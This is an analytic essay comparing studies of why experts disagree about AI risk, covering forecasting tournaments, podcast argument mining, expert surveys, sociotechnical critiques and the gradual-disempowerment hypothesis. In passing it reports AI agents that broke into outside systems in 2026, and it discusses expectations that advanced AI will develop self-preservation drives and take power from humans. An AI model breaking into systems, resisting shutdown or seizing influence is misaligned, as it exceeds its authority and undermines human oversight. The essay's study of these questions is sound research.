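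Many of the forecasts rested on broader assumptions about history. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Its members also put more trust in arguments with many steps, which sceptics tended to consider a poor guide to the future. Another reader of the institute's summary suggested that this difference in trust may have little to do with temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs an argument for it, while a sceptic can point to the past. Kulveit and colleagues, with their six claims, also have to argue for such a break.

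The study was small, and the researchers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap can't be used to estimate how much experts in general disagree.

### Taking podcast arguments apart

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, compared the views of people who in many cases had never debated each other. They used transcripts from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews with many AI researchers and executives. Language models summarised each guest's views on the effects of AI and split the summaries into conclusions and premises. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

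The models sorted premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for claims that couldn't both be true. If resolving one contradiction would also resolve another, they counted only the first as a root of the disagreement.

In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people will have AI assistants that block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that new techniques will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug, while the system kept modifying itself.

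The models found seven clashes between LeCun and Yampolskiy and traced them to three underlying questions. The first is the forecasting question of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four of the other clashes depend on it. The second is the causal question of whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third is whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to each new technology applies to a disaster that leaves no second chance. None of the three is about values, since both men consider extinction unacceptable.

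The models labelled the third root "factual", but another reader might call it a causal question or a forecast, because nobody can look up whether an old pattern will hold for a new danger. The overall percentages depend on thousands of such labelling decisions.

In arguments about existential risk, 40.1% of the roots were causal claims, 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were claims about current facts, and about 15% concerned values and definitions. In arguments about jobs, forecasts made up 47.8% of the roots, causal claims 37.8%, and values and definitions only about 7%. In arguments about AI and human relationships, causal claims were still the largest category, at 42.3%, but forecasts made up only 10.7%, and values and definitions together about 40%. This last debate was small, and its larger share of values was not statistically significant.

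Disagreements about values and definitions correspond roughly to framing disagreements. Koçak and colleagues' causal category includes claims about what makes AI improve as well as claims about what would follow from a given level of capability, so it doesn't follow that 40.1% of the dispute over existential risk would remain if both sides agreed on a forecast of the technology.

The pair most relevant to structural risk is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree on the causal questions of whether the gains will go to a few people and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about values, specifically whether a change that is good on average is acceptable when it badly hurts some people.

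Many of the paired optimists and pessimists didn't contradict each other. One person couldn't consistently hold both conclusions in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, but this was true of only 37% on jobs and 26% on relationships. On relationships, for example, an optimist may argue that chatbots relieve loneliness and a pessimist that human company is better, and both can be right.

Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. The arguments therefore seem reliable, but the percentages also depend on how the models matched and labelled the clashes. The method also counts roots without weighing their importance. Someone might change her mind on four small causal points and still keep her conclusion because of one deeply held value.

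Speakers also leave values unstated more often than any other kind of premise, and Koçak and colleagues had the models infer missing premises. They cite Rosenberg's study as independent evidence that the dispute isn't mainly moral. But Rosenberg's participants were estimating the probability of an event that nearly everyone would consider terrible, so they had little opportunity to disagree about values.

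### Tools and agents

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and most of the people Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. At least a fifth of respondents must have held views from both clusters, since 43% thought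 catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them.

This division looks much like the dispute over agency, but it doesn't show whether that dispute is about forecasts or words. One of the statements was "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives". A respondent could agree because she expected AI to remain a passive program that answers questions, in which case the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 ought to change her mind. Another could agree because she thinks a machine's goals always belong to the people who built or instructed it, and the break-ins wouldn't change her mind. Both would give the same answer, although the first doubts that AI will have functional agency and the second denies that it has intentional agency.

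Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The more familiar respondents were with the idea, the less likely they were to consider catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The correlation may also arise because people who are already worried read more about the subject.

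Rosenberg's results for the sceptics are strong evidence against this explanation. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could explain the concerned group's arguments, but barely changed their views. Field also had respondents read a short text about AI, and found no clear effect on their opinions. Field's survey has weaknesses, since only about 10% of the 1,090 people emailed replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers.

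### When the wording changes the forecast

Even a single-number forecast can contain a disagreement about framing. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from a panel of AI experts and others. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could produce a song as good as a major label's. The average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

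Critics objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious, so people who expected less progress had no option to choose. A co-author of the report replied that respondents were asked which scenario would match best, so anyone who expected less could choose the slow one. The co-author added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true, but one of the critics thought the same paragraph described something close to human-level AI.

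The question asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when they looked back in 2030, so their answers weren't probabilities of the scenarios. An expert who is certain that progress will be mixed, and that half the panel will call it rapid, should answer 50% for the rapid scenario. Another expert might give the same answer because she sees an even chance of either almost no progress or progress so rapid that everyone would agree on it. The institute accepted this criticism and changed its report, which now gives the 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

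Wording can enormously change people's estimates of small probabilities. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Rosenberg's two groups answered the same questions and had weeks to think, so wording can't explain why their estimates ended up about 170 times apart. But its effect is a good reason not to compare numbers from different surveys.

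### Would sociotechnical critics answer the same way?

Rosenberg's sceptics expected much more from AI than many sociotechnical critics do. They doubted that AI would kill everyone by 2100, but they put a 90% chance on AI outperforming people in almost all cognitive work. Their view is closer to that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect capable AI and slow change, than to that of Bender, who rejects the promoters' claims altogether. Disagreement about capability could account for more of the dispute with critics like Bender than it did in 2023.

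Framing could also account for more of the disagreement. Rosenberg's participants all agreed to spend weeks estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks this question distracts people from wrongful arrests has little reason to join, and if she did, her estimate wouldn't reflect that objection. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed the unstated assumptions behind ideas of existential risk from AI, note that these ideas treat AI as a potentially autonomous agent. A critic can reject that assumption before making any forecast.

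Koçak and colleagues cite Bender and Hanna's book as an example of the view that existential risk diverts attention from more urgent problems. But the study's method compares people only when they are discussing the same topic, so it can't count disagreement over which topic deserves attention. The 15% the study attributes to values and definitions in the existential risk debate is therefore probably too low for a debate that included critics like Bender and Hanna.

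Some of Field's respondents sound like the two sides of this dispute. Asked about the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another complained that people think of rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as rising inequality. The two answers have much in common, but neither view could show up in the survey's clusters because none of its nine statements mentioned companies, institutions or inequality.

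The studies also capture structural-risk researchers' views poorly. Under Rosenberg's definition, a future in which eight billion people live comfortably but have no influence over anything isn't an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues could be nearly certain of that future and still give a low probability of existential catastrophe.

It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 5% or the 25.7% to the dispute over gradual disempowerment. The finding that seems more likely to apply is that people can agree that very capable AI is coming and still differ by centuries about when it will take over from humans. Even on that question, a critic might refuse to name a year because she thinks companies, rather than AI, would displace people. If the form required an answer, she might write "never", as three of the sceptics did, and the results would count her disagreement about framing as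 a forecast.

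## What would remain in dispute under a shared forecast?

Suppose a structural-risk researcher and a sociotechnical critic each estimate the probability of gradual disempowerment by answering the same three questions. How likely is highly capable AI by some agreed date? If it arrives, how likely are institutions to hand it most of their decisions? If they do, how likely are people to lose their influence permanently? Each person multiplies their three answers to get an overall estimate. The numbers in this example are invented.

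| | Capable AI | Delegation, if AI is capable | Lost influence, if institutions delegate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| Critic | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.024 |
| Critic with the researcher's forecast | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.108 |
| Researcher with the critic's forecast | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.070 |

The two estimates start 29.1 percentage points apart. If the critic adopts the researcher's capability forecast and keeps her other answers, the gap shrinks to 20.7 points, a reduction of about 29%. If the researcher adopts the critic's forecast instead, the gap shrinks to 4.6 points, a reduction of about 84%.

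The forecast's share of the disagreement therefore depends on who moves, because each probability multiplies the others. If both people give capable AI the same probability p, the remaining gap is

p × (0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.23 × p

Their causal disagreement matters a great deal if capable AI is nearly certain, and very little if it will probably never exist. Averaging the two results gives about 57%, the same as using 0.55, the midpoint between their forecasts. The midpoint is a convenient convention, but there is no particular reason to think it is the right forecast.

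They could avoid this problem by comparing ratios. The ratio of the researcher's estimate to the critic's falls from 13.1 to 2.9, whichever forecast they share. On a logarithmic scale, like the one Rosenberg and colleagues used, sharing a forecast closes 58% of the gap. But the scale is a choice, and a government deciding how much to spend on a risk may care more about percentage points than ratios.

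Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying capability, autonomy and access to assess every danger, because people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy. The example largely avoids this objection because it describes only one route to disempowerment. But it leaves out harms that don't require highly capable AI, such as Critch and Russell's story about a program that keeps innocent people out of work by predicting their arrest.

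The product also doesn't account for how the questions are framed. Suppose the last question asked whether most people would lose their influence, either to machines or to the machines' owners. The critic might then answer 0.9 instead of 0.3, without changing her mind about what would happen. With the researcher's forecast of capability, her overall estimate would be 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 32.4%, slightly more than the researcher gave for the original question.

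Even the question about capability involves framing. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) argues that benchmarks help shape what a model appears to be rather than simply recording it. A critic who agrees might refuse to give a probability until someone explained what "capable" meant and who had decided. That demand is reasonable for a benchmark, but a bank that lost less money with a program than with its loan officers would dismiss the officers without waiting for an answer.

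### If AI stopped improving today

If AI never improved beyond its December 2026 level but companies and governments kept installing it, permanent human disempowerment would be very unlikely, because society would still depend on nurses, plumbers and soldiers. Critics already share several of the concerns that would remain.

Bender describes AI as a means of centralising power, which goes first to the companies that control the data and computers. She also cites a study of computer vision research, which found that in the 1990s about as many papers contributed to surveillance patents as contributed only to other kinds of patent. By the 2010s, the number contributing to surveillance patents had grown fivefold, while the number contributing only to other kinds had barely changed. She notes that facial recognition can have life-and-death consequences whether it is accurate or fails. Kulveit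 and colleagues worry about surveillance because a government that can predict protests has less reason to listen to its citizens. Neither concern requires better AI than exists now.

Both sides also expect AI companies to use their money to influence the law. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation to protect future profits, and Bender and Hanna could have made the same point.

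*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) tries to connect the two kinds of concern. It argues that the social and political effects of existing systems could make other threats to humanity worse, even if nobody ever builds artificial general intelligence. Critics could accept this causal claim, but many would probably still object to the reasoning, because it seems to make a wrongful arrest more important if it contributes to a later catastrophe.

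Early decisions about AI could also be hard to reverse. Jedlička compares them to the choice of railway gauge. An act of Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" in 1846, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty in the United States. Later railway companies had to live with those choices, whether or not they were the best ones. A bank that has closed its loan department and built its records around one supplier's program would similarly have to live with its choice, even if the program never improved.

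The two sides would still disagree about international competition. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as a real pressure on states to adopt AI. Bender mentions American politicians' appeals to an arms race with China as part of a struggle for power between nations, and criticises the wider idea that AI is inevitable and everyone must race towards it. Both accounts could be right, because a government that wrongly believes it is in a race may start one.

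Structural-risk researchers and sociotechnical critics might also disagree about remedies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Bender cites the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs an impact to protect the passengers, and the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the organisation that installed it. If the law required a loan officer to sign 200 of a program's recommendations a day, she might have no time to correct its mistakes but still lose her job over a discriminatory refusal. Neither paper discusses this exact case, but it shows how a measure against disempowerment could produce one of the harms critics document.

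### If AI could do nearly all human work

If AI could do almost any job reliably and cheaply, critics would have to give up their claims that the products don't work and that correct answers are a matter of chance. Their complaint about badly paid data workers would also change. Companies might stop exploiting people who label data because they no longer hired any, and those workers might object to losing their jobs. Writers and artists whose work companies had used without paying would still have a grievance.

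Bender has said that some of her objections don't depend on how well AI works. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she said she doesn't want a future in which people interact with screens instead of one another, even "setting aside" the technology's failure to do what its sellers promise. Her example was a person with a medical question. An old-fashioned search might lead the person to a hospital's website, a television doctor's page and a forum for patients. The person learns which sources to trust by comparing them, and may meet others with the same illness on the forum. A chatbot blends the sources into one answer. A more accurate chatbot would reduce the harm from not knowing where the information came from, but the person still wouldn't meet another patient.

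Bender told KQED that automatic transcription can be reasonable, depending on the conditions of the workers who helped produce it, where the training data came from, what happens to the user's recordings, and whether somebody can check the result. Only the last of these concerns the quality of the transcript, so a perfect transcription program could still be unacceptable on the other grounds.

Bender's appeal to Weizenbaum is more ambiguous. In the passage she quotes, he accepts that "Computers can make judicial decisions" but says that people ought not to give them such tasks. That sounds like an objection to machine judges however good they are, but his reason was that nobody knew how to make computers wise. If judges came to consider a program wiser than themselves, anyone relying on Weizenbaum would have to decide whether he objected to all machines or only to foolish ones. Bender's complaint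 about Albania's chatbot minister suggests that, in politics at least, she would object even to a wiser chatbot, because voters elected officials to use their own judgement.

A similar objection applies to war. Bender cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argues that talk of accurate weapons confuses hitting the chosen target with choosing the right one. A missile can hit its target and still kill someone who posed no threat. Better AI might more reliably identify people who fit the military's criteria, but someone would still have to justify those criteria.

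People who are not sociotechnical critics also disagree about what very capable AI would do to human influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, predicts that AI will become increasingly important to the economy and says there is a good chance that, as things stand, the returns will go to the few companies that own it. But it also predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so it relies on politics to protect them from disempowerment.

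Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, is much less confident that votes would be enough. He told 80,000 Hours that citizens with no work might become something like full-time activists, since persuading the government to pay their group more would be the only way to get ahead. Politics would become more unstable, and governments would have a reason to keep citizens away from power. His account is speculative, but it explains how democracy could weaken even if it worked well when the jobs disappeared. A shared forecast of AI capability wouldn't settle the disagreement between Duvenaud and the legal paper. Evidence from countries where many people already live on state payments might help a little, although those countries still need workers.

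### Machines or their owners?

Bender complains that people say "AI is thirsty" when they mean that companies use a lot of water to run data centres. In the KQED interview, she said that such language leaves out the people involved, hides who is accountable and makes the systems sound more impressive. The same objection seems to apply to "AI is gaining power".

Some critics go further and build the loss of power into the definition of AI. Bender quotes the researcher Ali Alkhatib, who calls AI an ideological project to "shift authority and autonomy away from individuals, towards centralized structures of power". This is close to what structural-risk researchers fear, except that Alkhatib thinks it is already happening and that people are doing it. A drawback of his definition is that we can't use it to ask whether a particular AI system takes power away from anyone, because a system that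 didn't wouldn't count as AI.

Structural-risk researchers can reply that they already consider the power of AI's owners. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that economic power concentrated among AI owners could turn into political power and make everyone else's interests less relevant. Kulveit and colleagues note that the existing debate often focuses on AI concentrating power among a small group of humans, and they want people to also consider that AI systems could end up with much of the power in practice.

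Part of this dispute is factual. Suppose the bank's directors want their program to lend less to casinos and more to farmers. If they can make that change and check that it worked, they are in charge, and "AI decides who gets credit" is misleading. If the program has become so complicated that nobody can tell whether the change worked, they have lost control in practice, even if they still have it legally. Or they might make the change successfully, but the bank goes out of business a year later because its rivals kept lending to casinos. In that case, it would be misleading to say that either the directors or the program had the power.

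Other parts of the dispute are harder to settle with facts. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. A critic could object that income from an AI system belongs to its owner, so a separate category would hide who was getting rich. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that counting it as capital would hide how little the owner decided. Statisticians could reduce the problem by recording both who receives the income and who or what chooses how to spend it, but they would still have to decide which figure to report most prominently.

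### Whose loss counts as humanity's?

Critics also distrust the word "humanity". Speaking to KQED, Bender quoted the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's response to people who want to merge with machines and transcend being human: "we have not all had the chance to be fully human". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related point about poorer countries. It criticises wealthy people in the global North for trying to minimise future suffering while ignoring existing suffering, and asks whose livelihood they have in mind, though it doesn't dismiss existential risk.

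The objection is a problem for the causal argument as well as the wording. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed" and that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them. But slave owners needed their slaves and colonial governments needed the people they forced to work, and both treated those people terribly.

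Kulveit and colleagues make a more cautious claim that is less vulnerable to this objection. They acknowledge that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while they still depended on people. In their view, dependence still left people with some influence and made systems eventually collapse if they failed to support basic human needs. Enslaved people could at least revolt or work slowly, and a society that didn't need them might have treated them even worse. But this makes dependence a much weaker protection than Duvenaud's remark suggests, and some people have less to lose than others if it disappears.

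"Humanity" does have a precise meaning in the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which says that everyone eventually loses influence, including the people who own the machines. Without that claim, the hypothesis would be hard to distinguish from a prediction of extreme inequality. If 500 people kept control of all the machines, the hypothesis would be false, and a critic who had predicted rule by billionaires would have been right.

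The losers might also include some people who now feel safe. Qureshi, summarising an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on concentrated power, reports the guest's view that almost everyone would lose if a tiny group took control, including some current elites and people at AI companies that fell behind. In principle, this gives rich and poor people a common interest in preventing such a takeover, but the guest also gives reasons they might fail to cooperate.

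The choice of words can affect who receives help. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and redistributing it to people. If the United States taxed its AI companies and paid every citizen a share, an unemployed loan officer in Ohio would benefit, but a data worker in Kenya who helped train the AI would get nothing. A plan to protect humanity needs to specify which government would pay people in other countries.

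### Who profits from a forecast?

Bender and Hanna argue that predictions of catastrophe and predictions of abundance are almost the same position. On KQED, Bender said that people who make either prediction agree that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about whether it will kill everyone or solve everyone's problems. She said that sellers of AI rely on "citations to the future", asking customers to judge a product by what a later version will do. She also urged listeners to reject the idea that AI is inevitable, which she described as an attempt to take away their ability to decide.

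This describes some marketing well, but it fits *Gradual Disempowerment* badly. Kulveit and colleagues write that people can still intervene, and their suggestions include limiting AI's autonomy, restricting its ownership of assets and taxing the revenue it generates. AI companies would have little reason to pay for that message. Hanna also told KQED that *AI 2027*'s lead author, Kokotajlo, works at OpenAI, but he left in 2024, the year before he published the scenario.

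A forecast can still help companies that its author dislikes. Jedlička uses the sociological idea of performativity, in which a description helps to create what it describes. Economic models, for example, can change how markets behave once traders use them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process they call anticipatory disinvestment. If employers and workers expect AI to take over a job, they stop investing in the skills the job requires and put the money into AI instead, which makes the takeover more likely. The researchers don't apply this idea to their own paper, but a persuasive forecast of human replacement could presumably have the same effect, since a student who believed it might decide not to train as a loan officer.

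Forecasts can also produce resistance. Jedlička points out that Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists, and that political movements then used his analysis to organise. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of transformative AI. A forecast's effect on AI companies therefore depends on who believes it and what they do next, so critics can't infer that effect from the forecast alone.

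*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment and so distracts from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation for the timing: ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and faster development then made more people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk brought in money, that money wouldn't necessarily distract from current harms. The paper accepts that technology executives who oppose regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from those harms, but they could do so without mentioning extinction.

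### Does one danger crowd out the other?

Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, and they think two arguments help keep the groups apart. The distraction argument is that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes talent, funding and attention away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative future risk. The scoping argument, from the safety side, is that ethics researchers ask for things such as justice and inclusivity without saying how an engineer could build them into a system.

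The distraction argument rests partly on a forecast that the catastrophes are unlikely. Someone who expected AI to replace most workers within three years would not consider preparing for that a distraction. If both sides shared such a forecast, only the argument's claim about priorities would remain, that people AI is harming now should get help before people it may harm later.

Roytburg and Miller don't try to settle either argument, and their data can't settle them. They counted 2,874 papers that used only safety vocabulary and 2,959 that used only ethics vocabulary, so safety research hasn't driven ethics research out of the 12 conferences they studied. But nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the interest in catastrophic risk, and the study didn't measure funding.

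The two fields are also less separate than their headline figure suggests. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had used vocabulary from both fields. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore comes from how academic networks are built, not from a quarrel between safety and ethics.

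Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on individual readers. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

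Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause such harms, perhaps because a frightening story makes AI look more dangerous in general. Every group in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

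In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the number of tests, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so one such result isn't surprising. The third experiment's failure to reproduce it is good evidence that readers don't simply replace concern about immediate harms with concern about existential risk.

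The more plausible version of the distraction argument is about institutions, and the experiments don't test it. A newspaper may drop a story about wrongful arrests to print one about extinction, so its readers never get the chance to worry about the arrests. Readers' concerns also don't show how a regulator divides its staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

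Politicians noticed existential risk in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* lists the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament among the places where people discussed it. Hanna told KQED that Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, asked participants at the eighth of his nine AI forums for their probability of doom. That time could have gone to deepfake pornography or automated weapons, two of the harms she would have preferred to discuss. But one forum out of nine doesn't show that senators would otherwise have passed a law on either.

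Better evidence would have to come from budgets and staff schedules. Researchers could compare how much funders and regulators spent on discrimination, surveillance and working conditions before and after existential risk became prominent. They would also need to know where the money came from. A philanthropist who funds research on extinction might otherwise have given the money to malaria, in which case no money was taken from work on biased algorithms. A regulator with 50 employees does face a tradeoff, because an inspector who spends a week testing models for catastrophic risks can't spend that week investigating a bank for discrimination.

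The scoping argument is weaker than it first appears because it assumes that the remedy belongs in the software. In Selbst and colleagues' example, a judge can treat defendants unfairly whatever their risk scores, so a court may need a new rule rather than a better program. A programmer can't act on an instruction to "make the system just", but a court could start next month to record every case in which a judge overrules the score and publish the results by race.

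Structural-risk researchers are poorly placed to make this argument anyway, because an engineer would find one of their own proposals at least as hard to implement as justice. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their most ambitious proposal is to align a whole civilisation of interacting people and machines, and they say this needs fundamental research because it is unclear what it would mean for such large systems to serve individuals.
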